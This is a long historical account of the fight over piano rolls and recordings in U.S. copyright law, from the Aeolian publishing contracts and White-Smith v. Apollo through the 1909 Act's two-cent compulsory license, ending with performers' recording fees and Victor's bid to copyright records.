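G. Howlett Davis held about twenty-seven American patents on self-playing instruments and was apparently the inventor Sousa mocked in Appleton's. He told the committees at the hearings that Aeolian, the publishers and the composers formed a "complete monopolistic octopus". He called Aeolian its head and brains, the publishers' association its body, the individual publishers its "writhing arms", and the composers its suckers, and the audience applauded.

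Davis had his own reasons to dislike Aeolian. He had worked with the company for two years, left after a dispute over what it would pay for his inventions, and complained that it had persecuted him in the courts ever since. A roll company that used his patents had also warned him that it would have to close if the copyright bill passed. But he said he had seen the contracts himself, and later the same day O'Connell produced two of them.

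Davis had also used the Copyright Office's records to trace paragraph (g) to an amendment that a Mr. Bacon had offered on behalf of the Music Publishers' Association. Walter Bacon, a member of the association's copyright committee, was treasurer of the White-Smith Music Publishing Company, the plaintiff in Aeolian's test case. If Davis read the records correctly, an officer of White-Smith had asked Congress to create a right over rolls that the company was also asking the courts to recognize.

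Herbert called the charge that publishers controlled composers "absolutely untrue". He had no contract for his next work and could take it to whoever made the best offer. Sousa said that his publisher did not belong to the association and that no maker of mechanical instruments had ever approached him. O'Connell conceded that Herbert and Sousa were "too big" for Aeolian to control, but thought they were the only two American composers who were. Nathan Burkan, the publishers' lawyer, interrupted to ask about Reginald de Koven and Julian Edwards.

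Two more famous names did not help the ordinary songwriter much. Low argued that such a composer needed a large publisher to sell many copies, and that the publisher could insist on buying all the rights for the usual sheet-music royalty. This was realistic, since White-Smith's contract had paid Geibel nothing on tens of thousands of quartet arrangements. Still, Aeolian's contracts bound publishers, not composers, so a writer who disliked the terms could at least look for a publisher that had not signed.

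O'Connell's clients faced a more direct threat because they made pianos but bought their rolls from Aeolian or independent manufacturers. He feared that "there will be no open market whatever". Paul says that Aeolian's rolls worked only on Aeolian's machines, so its exclusive rights would have deprived every other make of instrument of music. O'Connell's testimony complicates this explanation, since his clients could hardly have bought rolls from Aeolian unless some of its rolls fitted other makers' instruments. But Aeolian could still have done the same damage by raising its prices or refusing to sell.

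Supporters of the bill replied that paragraph (g) applied only to music copyrighted after the new law took effect. Cameron, the lawyer for the American Graphophone Company, answered that a manufacturer with only old music to sell would be out of business within eighteen months, because the public wanted the latest tunes. O'Connell doubted that even old music was safe, because other clauses of the bill protected new arrangements and reproductions for fifty years. He thought Aeolian could use those clauses to claim exclusive rights by being the first to cut a roll of a Beethoven sonata. Representative John Chaney said he thought O'Connell was right.

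A court ruling that existing law already covered rolls would have been worse for Aeolian's rivals than paragraph (g), because it would have given Aeolian control of every song still in copyright in the catalogs of more than eighty publishers.

Aeolian sent nobody to the June hearings. At its request, Burkan published a pamphlet denying the charge of monopoly. According to Mostly IP History, he admitted that Aeolian had contracts with many of the major publishers and had already spent $50,000 on the litigation, equivalent to more than $1.2 million in 2018. But he pointed out that the company had not signed all the publishers, and that the contracts gave it no rights over phonograph records.

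Burkan was right about records, because the contracts excluded phonographs. Cameron had claimed that the Victor and Edison companies were arranging a similar scheme for disks and cylinders, but he offered no documents. Victor's lawyer denied the claim, and the publishers' association stated in writing that Victor had no such contracts with its members. Still, the exclusion of records did not help O'Connell's clients, whose instruments could not play them. Aeolian did not need every publisher either, because a rival limited to the other publishers' songs would have had trouble offering the current hits. Mostly IP History finds that even Burkan's reply leaves the impression that Aeolian would have dominated the player-piano market.

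Bacon returned to the subject in March 1909, just after the new Copyright Act became law. In a statement quoted in Henn's study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, he said that "the mechanical instrument people" had greatly exaggerated the danger so that composers and publishers would get no protection. He had begged Aeolian to answer the charges, but the company had kept "an honorable and dignified silence".

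Bacon had a point about the motives of the manufacturers who warned of monopoly, since they were using other people's songs without paying and would have been glad to continue. But he had an obvious interest in playing down an arrangement his own company had joined, and he called the charges absurd without disputing the terms of the contracts. Those terms are the best evidence of whether the threat of monopoly was real. They gave one manufacturer exclusive rights in most of the important catalogs for at least a generation, which seriously threatened competition in rolls, though not in records.

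### The test case

White-Smith sued the Apollo Company in the federal circuit court in New York in June 1902, about a month after Aeolian announced that it had enough signatures. Apollo sold player pianos made by the Melville Clark Piano Company of Chicago, one of Aeolian's main competitors. It also sold rolls from the Q. R. S. Company, whose director, Ernest Clark, was Melville Clark's brother. The suit concerned rolls of Geibel's "Kentucky Babe" and "Little Cotton Dolly".

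Paul thinks White-Smith may have chosen these songs because Geibel was blind. Its lawyer had Geibel testify that an accident had blinded him when he was nine days old, and that he composed in his head and dictated the notes to an assistant. This drew attention to the difference between a composition and its written copy, and helped the argument that copyright should protect the composition. Paul admits that no document confirms the theory. A simpler explanation is that White-Smith had to sue over songs it owned, and "Kentucky Babe" was a big seller that a rival had put on a roll.

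Both sides called composers to testify about whether piano rolls harmed them. De Koven said that rolls had reduced his sheet-music sales and he deserved to be paid whether his idea was on a record, a roll or a printed page. George Schleiffarth, an older songwriter from Chicago, testified for Apollo that he welcomed anything that brought his tunes to the public, including a roll played on a street corner. He had often asked his publishers to allow rolls and records of his music.

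Their disagreement probably had a lot to do with how publishers had paid them. Schleiffarth belonged to a generation that usually sold songs outright, and he estimated that some 1,500 compositions had earned him about $5,000 over three decades. A popular roll might help him get a better price for his next song, whereas any royalty on an old one would have gone to the publisher who owned it. Some publishers also wanted the publicity. Ernest Clark testified that the firm of Charles K. Harris had sent Q. R. S. a package of sheet music and asked it to make rolls of the songs. By 1906 Harris belonged to the association asking Congress for control over rolls.

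### Could anyone read a roll?

White-Smith first tried to show that a piano roll was a form of musical notation, which would make a roll of "Kentucky Babe" a written copy of the song. Paul describes the evidence in detail. George Gow, a music professor at Vassar College, drew the opening of a Christmas chant in several systems of notation, from ninth-century neumes through the modern staff and tonic sol-fa to the holes of a piano roll. He turned the roll sideways so that its pattern rose and fell with the melody, as the other versions did. He testified that musicians would sing the tune the same way from any of these systems they understood. Oscar Gunz, an expert on music patents, gave a much longer history in which each notation improved on the one before. He described several recently patented notations and concluded that the perforated roll was another of them.

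Apollo's lawyers did not dispute the history, but they kept asking whether anyone could read a roll. Walter Damrosch, the conductor of the New York Symphony Orchestra, said that he could not, but that a "musician-mechanic" who made rolls for a living could. When asked, he admitted that he did not know such a person. Horatio Parker, a composer and professor at Yale, said that a record of a composition did not have to be legible. The lawyers then asked whether a roll was a record for the ear, and Parker replied, with some irritation, that people can hear a reproduction but not the record itself.

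Leonard McWhood, who taught at Vassar and Columbia, had also testified that rolls worked as notation, and Apollo's lawyers invited him to transcribe one. He gave up after twenty minutes, and the part he had finished was inverted.

Ernest Clark testified that in all his years of making rolls, he had never been able to place a note accurately without a graduated rule that matched each position on the paper to a note. Rhythm was even harder, because holes of different lengths could represent the same note value. Different makes of player piano also used different layouts.

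This was convincing evidence that musicians did not read rolls, but it did not prove that rolls were unreadable. Clark used his rule to test and correct rolls, so he was getting notes from the paper, though slowly. The committees heard the same dispute in June 1906. Frank Currier, the chairman of the House committee, said he could tell the notes on a roll just as well as on the printed sheet, and O'Connell answered that music was apparently not one of his accomplishments. O'Connell then held up two rolls of the same Sousa march, cut to different sizes for different machines. Senator Reed Smoot thought anyone could see they were the same piece. When O'Connell asked whether anybody could name the notes, Richard Bowker of the American Copyright League, an authors' group, said he could, by laying the right scale across the paper. O'Connell replied that White-Smith had tried to prove this in court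 and had failed.

After McWhood's failure, White-Smith's lawyers put less weight on legibility. At the final argument in December 1904, Edwin Brown had a pianist play a roll of Herbert's "Badinage" twice, first ignoring the expression marks printed on it and then following them. The court enjoyed the performance, but the rolls in the case had no such marks. Brown now argued mainly that the Constitution was meant to protect composers against "everything which multiplies their work" for sale without their consent. On that view, it would not matter whether anyone could read a roll.

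Judge John Hazel ruled for Apollo in June 1905. The federal appeals court in New York unanimously agreed on May 25, 1906, less than two weeks before the hearings opened in Washington. On whether people could read the rolls, the appeals judges found the great preponderance of the evidence against White-Smith. They added that even if somebody could read a roll, that would show only a "possibility of use as distinguished from an actual use". Customers bought rolls to play on a machine, and nobody was using them in place of sheet music.

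### The Supreme Court

After the case reached the Supreme Court, Apollo asked the justices to dismiss it because too little money was at stake. Mostly IP History, which found the motion in the case file, finds it odd that Apollo would pass up vindication after coming so far, and suggests that Apollo may have been a willing defendant in a friendly test case and that Aeolian may have wanted to end the case before it lost. This seems unlikely, given the rivalry between Aeolian and Melville Clark and the way Apollo's lawyers treated White-Smith's witnesses. Apollo had already won twice, and a dismissal would have left its victory in place, so it had nothing to gain from a third hearing. The Court agreed to hear the case anyway, and the lawyers argued it on January 16 and 17, 1908.

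White-Smith and Apollo disagreed about what copyright protects. White-Smith argued that Congress meant to protect the composer's "intellectual conception", the order of notes that makes a melody, and that the copyright owner should therefore control every means of expressing that order. It reasoned that music is meant for the ear as writing is meant for the eye, so a device that brought the melody to the ear took what the composer had created. Apollo agreed that copyright exists to reward mental creation, but argued that Congress had chosen to do this by protecting a tangible object. For a song, Apollo said, this object was the printed sheet, and a competitor infringed only by reproducing it.

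Justice Day, writing for the Court, started with the earlier decisions in favor of roll and record makers. He did not think they strictly bound the Court, but he reasoned that Congress must have known about them. Congress had amended the copyright law several times without mentioning mechanical instruments, which suggested to him that it accepted those decisions.

Day found further support in the Berne Convention, an international copyright agreement of 1886 that allowed the manufacture of mechanical instruments that played protected tunes. The United States had not joined the convention, but in 1891 Congress had offered copyright to citizens of countries that gave Americans equal treatment. If American law covered piano rolls, foreign composers would have a right in the United States that Americans did not have abroad. Day did not believe Congress could have intended this.

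In 1908 the justices treated Congress's earlier inaction as a guide to the law. This argument was weaker than it looked, because Congress was by then considering several bills on the subject and, according to Henn's study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, its committees had postponed action until the Supreme Court ruled.

Day then turned to the statute, whose rules on deposited copies, printed notices and forfeited sheets made sense for printed music but not for a melody in the abstract. He concluded that Congress had dealt with a concrete thing rather than property rights in ideas. The 1897 amendment did not change this, because it concerned only public performance.

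The case therefore depended on what counted as a copy of the concrete thing. Day chose a definition offered by the expert witnesses, "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", which excluded sound. He reasoned that people who hear a machine play a song hear the original tune, and that calling those sounds a copy would give the word "a strained and artificial meaning". A composition, in his view, exists first in the composer's mind, and nobody can copy it until someone has put it into a form that others can see and read. This would mean that nobody could copy the songs of Geibel, who was blind, until his assistant had written them down.

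Day also reasoned that White-Smith's definition would apply equally to the cylinder of a music box, the record of a graphophone, and a pipe organ worked by similar devices. These were well known when Congress passed the copyright acts, and he doubted that Congress had meant to let courts suppress them by injunction.

He then asked whether a roll met the definition. Some witnesses had testified that a person with great skill and patience might learn to read one, but the weight of the evidence was "emphatically the other way", and manufacturers did not intend people to read rolls as they read sheet music. He held that rolls were parts of a machine, not copies. The Court ruled for Apollo on February 24, 1908.

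Day recognized that the ruling might let manufacturers use compositions "for which they pay no value", but he wrote that this was a matter for the legislature.

### Holmes's concurrence

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that Apollo should win, but only because so many courts and governments had already taken the same view. He wrote separately that the decision gave copyright "less scope than its rational significance" required.

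Holmes explained why in a short account of property. Ordinary property begins with possession of an object, and the owner has the right to keep other people from interfering with it. Copyright, he argued, stops people from doing things with their own paper and ink that they would otherwise be free to do, perhaps a thousand miles away and without the copyright owner ever finding out. Such an unusual restraint needed a statute and a time limit. It was justified because the author had invented a new "collocation", or arrangement, of lines, colors, sounds or words, and the law forbade reproducing that arrangement.

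It followed that "anything that mechanically reproduces that collocation of sounds ought to be held a copy". If the statute was too narrow, Congress should change it. On this view, the roll was a copy because it made a piano play Geibel's notes in Geibel's order, even though McWhood could not transcribe a roll. A phonograph record of the song would also be a copy, although nobody had ever claimed to be able to read its groove.

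Holmes gave the better account of what a songwriter creates, and his test was much closer to the one Sousa had wanted, which depended on what a listener could recognize. But Day read the statute more accurately, since it referred to sheets and printed notices. The two disagreed less than it appears, because both thought existing law did not cover rolls and both left the remedy to Congress.

Holmes thought Congress should extend the law except where "some extraneous consideration of policy" stood in the way. He did not say what he had in mind, but Congress already faced such a consideration in the Aeolian contracts.

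### Back to Congress

Publishers had spent years preparing for a defeat in court. According to Paul, one publisher told the Music Trade Review in May 1903, soon after the publishers' experts had struggled on the witness stand, that he and some colleagues would try to have the law changed. Low told the committees that "this same combination" had drafted a clause on piano rolls in the spring of 1904, though he found no evidence that anyone had introduced it. The publishers' lawyers rewrote paragraph (g) within two weeks of the appeals court's 1906 ruling against White-Smith. The new wording expressly covered any device that caused a machine to reproduce the music, so it would apply to a roll whether or not the roll was a copy.

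In reports issued early in 1907, the Senate committee supported full control for composers, with three members dissenting, while the House committee rejected any right over mechanical reproduction, with one member dissenting. Henn's study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary finds that the main objection was that Congress should wait for the Supreme Court to rule. The Court's decision against White-Smith removed that objection, and the committees resumed their hearings a month later, on March 26, 1908.

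The defeat helped composers in one respect. Opponents had argued that the Constitution allowed Congress to protect only "writings", and that no law could turn a roll or a record into one, but the justices suggested that Congress could deal with the matter. Henn reports that after their opinions only a very small minority still opposed any right, some on constitutional grounds and others because they did not want the public to pay more for music.

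The remaining disagreement was about whether the right should be absolute, and the contracts seriously weakened the composers' position on that question. In June 1906 Currier asked Davis whether he would object to paying a reasonable royalty if every company could use the music on the same terms. Davis said, with some reservations, that he would not. Later in Davis's testimony, Currier raised the possibility that one company might get control of all the copyrights through an arrangement with the publishers. "That is what they have done, sir," Davis replied. After O'Connell produced the contracts, Currier asked him the royalty question too, and O'Connell said his clients would not object. The idea behind the compulsory license of 1909 was already under discussion on the day the contracts became public.

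By the spring of 1908, the bills had begun to address the fear of a monopoly. Under a bill Representative Campbell introduced on April 6, anyone who broke a federal or state antitrust law would lose their copyrights in music and in devices for reproducing it. Aeolian had paid for six years of litigation to establish a right over piano rolls, but its contracts had become the main argument against giving composers full control of that right.

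## The two-cent compulsory license in the 1909 Act

In December 1907 the chairmen of both patents committees still sided with the manufacturers. Frank Currier in the House and Reed Smoot in the Senate introduced bills under which a roll or record would not count as an arrangement or adaptation of a song, so its maker would owe the composer nothing. The Talking Machine World (1908) reported that these bills reflected the record makers' views, while a competing bill from Senator Kittredge supported the publishers. Fifteen months later, Congress passed another of Currier's bills, which entitled the owner of a new song to two cents for every roll or record of it. In exchange, the owner had to accept a compulsory license, which meant that once one company had permission to use a song, any other company could use it by paying the two cents.

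### Bargaining over the royalty

After the hearings of March 1908, Smoot suggested that the interested groups try to agree on a bill among themselves. According to Henn's study for the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, songwriters, piano manufacturers and talking-machine companies all supported a universal royalty, a fee that would let any manufacturer use a song. The songwriters and piano manufacturers thought two cents was reasonable, but the talking-machine companies considered it too much for cheap records.

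Henn relied on a trade paper's account from March 1909, which may make the agreement look quicker than it was. In October 1908 the Edison, Victor and Columbia companies joined the piano manufacturers' association in petitioning the secretary of state about an international copyright conference in Berlin. The petition, printed in the Talking Machine World's *The International Copyright Conference* (1908), describes the royalty amount as "not yet agreed upon". The companies were willing to pay composers if every manufacturer had the same right to the music, and they wanted "a square deal and nothing more". The parties apparently agreed on the principle several months before they agreed on the price.

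S. T. Cameron, the American Graphophone Company's lawyer, had explained the principle in a letter to Representative Eugene Leake on March 30. Leake had asked several witnesses why a royalty for composers should come with access for everybody, and Cameron thought they had answered poorly. He argued in The Talking Machine World's *Some Important Points* that the courts had left the public free to put published music on machines. Since composers were now asking the public to give up that freedom, he reasoned, it could fairly keep part of it by reserving the right to record any song for a fixed fee. He compared this to patents, which give inventors a monopoly in return for disclosing how their inventions work. The comparison did not help him much, because an inventor who had disclosed everything could still refuse to license anyone until the patent expired.

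Between May 1908 and February 1909, members of the House introduced eight bills that combined a new right for composers with some form of compulsory license. The earliest, whose sponsor Henn does not name, matches The Talking Machine World's description of a bill by Representative Washburn.

| Date | Sponsor | Royalty | Could the owner keep a song off all machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4, 1908 | Probably Washburn | The lowest rate any licensee paid for the same class of instrument; otherwise a percentage left blank | Yes |
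| May 12, 1908 | Sulzer | Two cents a record; 10 percent of the marked retail price for rolls | No |
| May 12, 1908 | Currier | Two cents; one cent for small disks and cylinders | No |
| May 21, 1908 | Sulzer | 10 percent of the marked retail price | Yes |
| December 19, 1908 | Barchfeld | The rate in the owner's contract with another company; 10 percent of the selling price, and at least two cents, if the owner made the rolls or records | Yes |
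| January 5, 1909 | Sulzer | The same as Barchfeld's | Yes |
| January 28, 1909 | Washburn | 5 percent of the manufacturer's receipts | Yes |
| February 15, 1909 | Currier | Two cents | Yes |

On a roll marked at a dollar, Sulzer's first bill would have given the copyright owner ten cents, five times the two cents under Currier's. The two May 12 bills would also have taken away the owner's power to refuse, so anyone who paid could have put a song on a machine, even if the composer objected. Currier had given way on this point by February.

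Barchfeld, who in October still supported full control for composers, proposed in December to let the market set the price. A copyright owner would negotiate with one company, file the contract with the Register of Copyrights, and then have to accept the same rate from every other company. The register would publish a weekly bulletin of these contracts for subscribers. But a publisher could agree on a high royalty with a favored company, charge it to that company's rivals, and secretly refund the favored company. Barchfeld evidently saw this danger, because the bill set penalties of $500 to $5,000 for false contracts and rebates, which would not have been needed with a flat fee.

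Sulzer and Barchfeld also wanted a royalty stamp on every roll or record. The manufacturer would buy stamps from the copyright owner, attach one to each article, and write initials and the date on it to prevent reuse. An owner who ran out of stamps could not sue. Sulzer's first bill also required a label with the maker's name and address, the song's title, the composer's name and the retail price. A composer could then have checked in any shop whether a company had paid. But the Edison company alone made 15,000 records a day, and initialing a stamp for each record of a new song would have taken considerable work. Congress replaced the stamps with monthly reports.

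Opposition from some music publishers kept any bill from reaching a vote before the session ended in June 1908. When Congress returned in December, a special House committee began working from the earlier bills. The Talking Machine World (1908) saw a "strong probability" that the manufacturers' opposition would delay the matter until the next Congress, a year away. Instead, the House Committee on Patents unanimously approved Currier's new bill on February 22, 1909, a week after he introduced it. The House amended and passed it, the Senate rushed it through a night session on March 3, and the president signed it the next day.

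### How section 1(e) worked

The U.S. Congress placed the new right in section 1(e) of *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909). This section gave the owner of a musical copyright the exclusive right to set the music down in any notation or in "any form of record" from which someone could read or reproduce it. An owner who had not yet allowed any mechanical use had all the control proposed in paragraph (g) in 1906, and could keep a song off machines entirely. A company that recorded it anyway faced an injunction and damages, and criminal charges if it acted willfully and for profit.

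The first use ended this control. If the owner made rolls or records of the song, permitted someone else to make them, or "knowingly acquiesced" when somebody did, "any other person" could make similar use of it for two cents on each part manufactured. "Parts" meant rolls, disks and cylinders. The word followed the Supreme Court's holding that a roll was part of a machine. The owner could still ask the first company for more than two cents. But that company would know that its competitors could use the same song for two cents as soon as it signed, so the legal fee probably limited privately negotiated fees too.

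Copyright owners who allowed any mechanical use had to file a notice at the Copyright Office and pay a recording fee. If they failed to file the notice, anyone they sued had "a complete defense". Henn finds that the courts limited this defense to claims about mechanical reproduction, although read literally it would also have protected someone who pirated the sheet music.

A company that relied on the license had to notify the owner by registered mail and send a duplicate of the notice to the Copyright Office. The owner could then demand a sworn report, due on the twentieth of each month, of how many rolls or records of the song the company had made in the previous month. Royalties on those rolls and records were due the same day.

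If a company had not paid within thirty days of a written demand, a court could award the owner costs, a lawyer's fee and an additional sum of up to three times the royalty. A company that had never sent its notice risked a further award and a temporary injunction until it paid. Henn notes that Congress worded these penalties so loosely that a court could have read them as allowing twelve or even sixteen times the royalty. Owners rarely invoked them. In 1918, a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered the American Music Roll Company to pay the publisher Leo Feist $373.74 in royalties, two cents for each of 18,687 rolls. The court also awarded a lawyer's fee and $100 for the company's later failure to report and pay each month.

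The word "part" also caused trouble, because the Act did not specify whether the royalty on a disk with a different song on each side was two cents or four. A Cleveland dealer told The Talking Machine World (1909) that double-sided disks were selling well.

Paying the royalty did not give anyone the right to play the roll or record in public for profit, which still required the copyright owner's permission. Playing music on a coin-operated machine was exempt unless customers had to pay to enter the place where it stood, but the manufacturer still owed two cents for the record inside. In *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909), the House Committee on Patents explained that a representative of a large music publisher had praised the "penny parlor", where people paid a coin to hear a tune, as an advertising medium. The committee understood that composers were satisfied as well,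 though it quoted only the publisher. Publishers had once welcomed piano rolls as advertising too.

Section 1(e) covered only music "published and copyrighted" after the Act took effect on July 1, 1909. Sousa's best-known march, "The Stars and Stripes Forever," dated from 1897, so it never earned a mechanical royalty in the United States. The Act did lengthen the copyright in older works, from a maximum of forty-two years to fifty-six, which could have protected the march's sheet music until 1953. But renewing an old copyright did not add the mechanical right. The publishing company of Edward B. Marks, one of the plaintiffs who had lost *Stern v. Rosey* in 1901, argued in the 1950s that a renewal was really a new copyright. A federal appeals court disagreed because it did not think Congress had meant to let an owner restrict recordings of a song that everyone had been free to record for years.

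Foreign composers qualified for the royalty only if their own countries gave Americans similar rights. The Talking Machine World believed in June 1909 that no country did, except possibly Italy. Until other governments changed their laws, a record company could use a new waltz from Vienna without paying the two cents a record it owed for a new Sousa march.

### What two cents was worth

The Music Trades, a trade paper that Henn quotes, gathered sales figures when the Act passed. In April 1908 Aeolian had printed a list of its best-selling rolls, each of which had sold more than 25,000 copies. At two cents a roll, 25,000 copies would earn $500. The record companies did not disclose their figures, but composers believed that "Love Me and the World Is Mine" had sold 100,000 records, and some put it at 150,000. The royalty on 100,000 records would be $2,000. These songs earned no royalties because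 they predated the Act, but a new song that sold as well would have.

The money went to the copyright owner, who was often the publisher, and the Act set no share for the composer. A composer whose contract promised half would have received $250 for the rolls and $1,000 for the records. A composer who had sold the song outright could expect nothing for the first twenty-eight years. After that, the Act let the composer, or the composer's family, take the renewal term. The House Committee on Patents noted that authors often sold their copyrights for small sums, and it thought they should benefit if the work lasted. A composer who sold a song in 1910 could begin collecting the two-cent royalty in 1938, if companies were still recording it.

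Even the full two-cent royalty was small compared with Sousa's income from sheet music. He earned $40,000 from "The Liberty Bell", and to match that he would have needed royalties on two million rolls or records.

Congress considered two cents roughly equal to 5 percent of the manufacturer's price, which implies a price of forty cents. That price was reasonable for the more expensive rolls but too high for most records. The 1909 census figures put the average factory value of a record at about eighteen cents, making two cents 11 percent. The average includes blanks, which may pull it down, but the talking-machine companies clearly had a reasonable complaint about cheap records. Currier's earlier idea of charging only one cent for small disks and cylinders would have met part of it. The flat fee was proportionally much smaller on expensive records. For one that retailed at $1.50, it was little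 more than 1 percent of the price.

The two-cent rate can also be compared with private contracts of the period. Aeolian's 1902 agreements had promised publishers about four to ten cents a roll. In 1905 the Fonotipia company of Milan agreed to pay a Berlin publisher 4 percent of its net price, a slightly lower percentage than Congress had in mind. But both companies were buying exclusive rights, and would be expected to pay more for a song their rivals could not use. Allowing for that, two cents was well below Aeolian's offer but fairly generous compared with Fonotipia's.

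The manufacturers decided to give the Act what The Talking Machine World called "a fair test", but they objected to owing the royalty on records they made but didn't sell, and on exports. A company that pressed 10,000 records and sold 6,000 would owe $200, or more than three cents for each record sold. The Columbia company later carried out eight of the nine steps in making some records in the United States and the last one in Canada, where it sold them. A federal court ruled in 1919 that it still owed the royalty.

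### Why Congress chose a license

Warfield sees Sousa's magazine article as part of a larger scheme to win public support for the new law. Such publicity may well have strengthened the case for paying composers something. By February 1909 the House Committee on Patents was writing that "justice and fair dealing" required it. But the dates limit how much influence Sousa's article could have had. Lawyers and inventors on the manufacturers' side had said they could accept a royalty in June 1906, three months before the article appeared, and the House committee rejected any mechanical right a few months after it appeared.

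The Supreme Court's decision fits the dates better. Congress had been waiting for it, and both committee chairmen changed their positions soon afterward. Currier was proposing a royalty by May, and by October The Talking Machine World listed Smoot as a supporter of a universal royalty too. Justice Holmes had urged Congress to widen copyright, but neither he nor Justice Day had proposed a license.

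The songwriter and publisher Charles K. Harris had a strong interest in the outcome because his ballads were popular with record buyers. But Henn's history of the bills mentions him only for those sales. Lobbying by Harris could help explain why Congress gave copyright owners a payment, but it would hardly explain a license that took away most of their control over that payment.

The publishers' side still influenced the Act's wording. In January 1907 Kittredge had introduced a bill that covered "any form of record in which the thought of an author may be recorded". Congress used the same phrase in the Act, and it echoes White-Smith's argument before the Supreme Court. The right in section 1(e) thus came largely from a bill the publishers supported, while the condition attached to it came from the manufacturers' demand for equal access.

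The best explanation for that condition is the fear of monopoly. The House Committee on Patents wrote that it had first considered giving composers full control, but the hearings convinced it that this would probably create "a mechanical-music trust". This account is slightly oversimplified, because in 1907 the committee had recommended giving composers no control at all. Still, witnesses had been describing the Aeolian contracts since 1906, so the committee did not invent the fear afterward to justify its bill. Mostly IP History finds that people widely understood the license as a way to stop another company from dominating the market as Aeolian might have.

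The committee also had the Fonotipia contract, which gave the company exclusive rights in the Berlin publisher's music in all countries for twenty years. Fonotipia promised to bring lawsuits to establish its monopoly, but the two sides agreed to file none in Germany until after the Berlin conference, to avoid exciting public opinion. One contract with one publisher was not the international trust that the committee feared, but the agreement to delay the German lawsuits must have looked bad. The committee also cited a distinguished American composer, whom it did not name, who said that people might have to pay the trusts for oil, sugar and tobacco, but "let us keep music free from a trust."

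Some critics doubted that the Constitution, which speaks of an "exclusive right", allowed Congress to grant a right that owners had to share. The committee replied that it was creating a new right and could attach conditions to it. There was also an early precedent in four state copyright laws of the 1780s, which, Henn notes, included a compulsory license if a book's owner did not supply enough copies at a reasonable price. The 1909 license went further because it applied even if the owner's price was reasonable.

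Fear of monopoly explains why every company got access, but not why the price was fixed. Barchfeld's plan would also have opened each song to everyone, but it would have let the market set the first price. Congress probably preferred a flat fee because it was simple and hard to evade with secret rebates. The fee also suited the manufacturers. According to The Talking Machine World, most of them were willing to pay if the law protected their existing investments and treated them all equally. The law protected those investments by excluding older songs, and the license ensured equal treatment.

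For new songs, the license made Aeolian's exclusive contracts nearly worthless. A publisher could still give Aeolian the first use of a song, but that permission would immediately allow Melville Clark and every other competitor to use it too.

### Copying a rival's roll

In 1912 Aeolian also used the Act to sue the Royal Music Roll Company of Buffalo, which had been duplicating its rolls. Royal did not deny the copying. Aeolian had permission from the copyright owners to make rolls of the songs, but Royal argued that this permission gave Aeolian only the use of the music.

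The case came before John Hazel, the judge who had ruled for Apollo in 1905. Hazel relied on the words "similar use of the copyrighted work" (opinion reproduced from The Music Trade Review in Rhodes, 2012, *Music Rolls and U.S. Copyright Law*). The copyrighted work was the song, so Royal could use the song under the license, but it had to make its own roll from the sheet music. It could not take advantage of the "skill and labor" that Aeolian had put into arranging and cutting its roll. Hazel also decided that Aeolian could sue even though it did not own the copyrights, because the Act allowed "any party aggrieved" to ask for an injunction.

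He granted a preliminary injunction that barred Royal from making or selling copies of Aeolian's rolls. Royal could still buy and resell genuine Aeolian rolls. The Music Trade Review expected the decision to have far-reaching effects, because most people in the trade had assumed the Act could not stop this kind of copying. Copying a competitor's finished roll had saved manufacturers the cost of an arranger. After the ruling, a company that paid its two cents still had to pay for its own arrangement. The songwriter gained nothing, since the royalty was the same however the company made the roll.

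Hazel's result was fair to Aeolian, but he had trouble justifying it under the statute. He conceded that rolls were "not strictly matters of copyright", and the House Committee on Patents had said it did not intend to extend copyright to "the mechanical reproductions themselves". His narrow reading of the license gave roll makers much of the protection that Congress had declined to provide. Henn cites later legal writers who criticized the decision and suggests that unfair competition law might offer protection instead.

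## Singers and players, whom the Act left out

The Copyright Act of 1909 gave performers no share of the two-cent royalty. Most earned only the fee or wage the record company had agreed to pay, whether the record sold a hundred copies or 100,000. High sales helped composers who had a share of the royalty but could hurt working musicians, because someone who owned a dance record might not need a dance band.

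Records were already replacing live musicians in the summer of 1906. The Talking Machine World (1906) reported that customers were ordering dance records by the dozen to replace the small orchestras at barn dances. At a wedding in Wayne County, Pennsylvania, a talking machine hidden in a clump of evergreens played the march from *Lohengrin*, and the paper described it as better than many orchestras. The players who lost such engagements were usually not the ones who made the records, so even a generous recording fee would not have compensated them.

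### What recording paid

Recording fees varied widely. Warfield reports that the Marine Band's players got a dollar an hour in 1890. In June 1906 Sousa told the committees in Washington that the companies paid the tenor Enrico Caruso $3,000 to make a record and a cornet player $4 "to blow one of his blasts into it".

Sousa was joking about how much more the public valued the human voice, but a month later the head of an unnamed record laboratory described a similarly wide range of pay to The Talking Machine World. His company spent about $100,000 a year on performers. It had paid the opera singer Edouard de Reszke $1,000 for three songs, which took about half an hour, and a woman from the grand opera $3,000 for three. Little-known singers got $2 a song. The best-paid of these singers earned $1,000 a song, five hundred times the lowest rate but a third of what Sousa and Victor Herbert said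 Caruso received.

Most of the $2 singers sang fifteen or twenty times a day, which would bring in $30 to $40. By 1906 the company had put most of its performers on salary, including three bands and a couple of quartets. The laboratory head said that most of them earned more than they would in vaudeville, and that almost all had given up the stage for steady work. As their employer he had reason to praise the wages, but he was also turning applicants away, since only about one in twenty-five came close to what he needed. He employed about ten men for every woman because the machines recorded male voices better. Some of his successful singers had failed in the theater for lack of looks or charm. These performers made their living from recording and had little reason to share Sousa's alarm.

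The work had been harder in the 1890s, when performers made records "by the round", playing the same piece dozens of times to meet demand. The bandleader Edward Issler and his five musicians sometimes did this for twelve hours a day, according to The Syncopated Times' *Labor Unions and Phonograph Workers*. But a popular title meant more hours in the studio, so the musicians' work grew with sales. Once companies could copy a master recording in quantity, one good performance could supply every customer. If a hit earned the song's owner $2,000 under the 1909 Act, a cornet player hired at Sousa's figure would still have made $4.

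The most famous opera singers, Caruso among them, could negotiate a royalty on each record sold. This gave them a continuing income from work they had done once, roughly what composers had to get from Congress. But their contracts bound only the companies that signed them. A rival that duplicated the disk owed the singer nothing, and neither did a café owner who played it to customers. Ordinary studio performers could not demand such terms, and the laboratory head mentioned only fees and salaries.

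### Victor's proposal to copyright records

Record companies had their own reason to worry about duplication. Herbert told the committees that record makers paid Caruso but not the composer. Frank Currier, who chaired the House committee, then asked whether a competing company could reproduce Caruso's record. Herbert assumed the law prevented it, but Currier thought there was "no protection at all".

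Horace Pettit, the lawyer for the Victor Talking Machine Company, spoke next. Victor would accept composers' control over recordings of new music, but it wanted copyright in the records themselves. He explained that Victor might pay a singer a thousand dollars for a record that somebody else could duplicate by copperplating. His amendments would have added "talking-machine records" to the bill's list of protected works and given them a term of fifty years.

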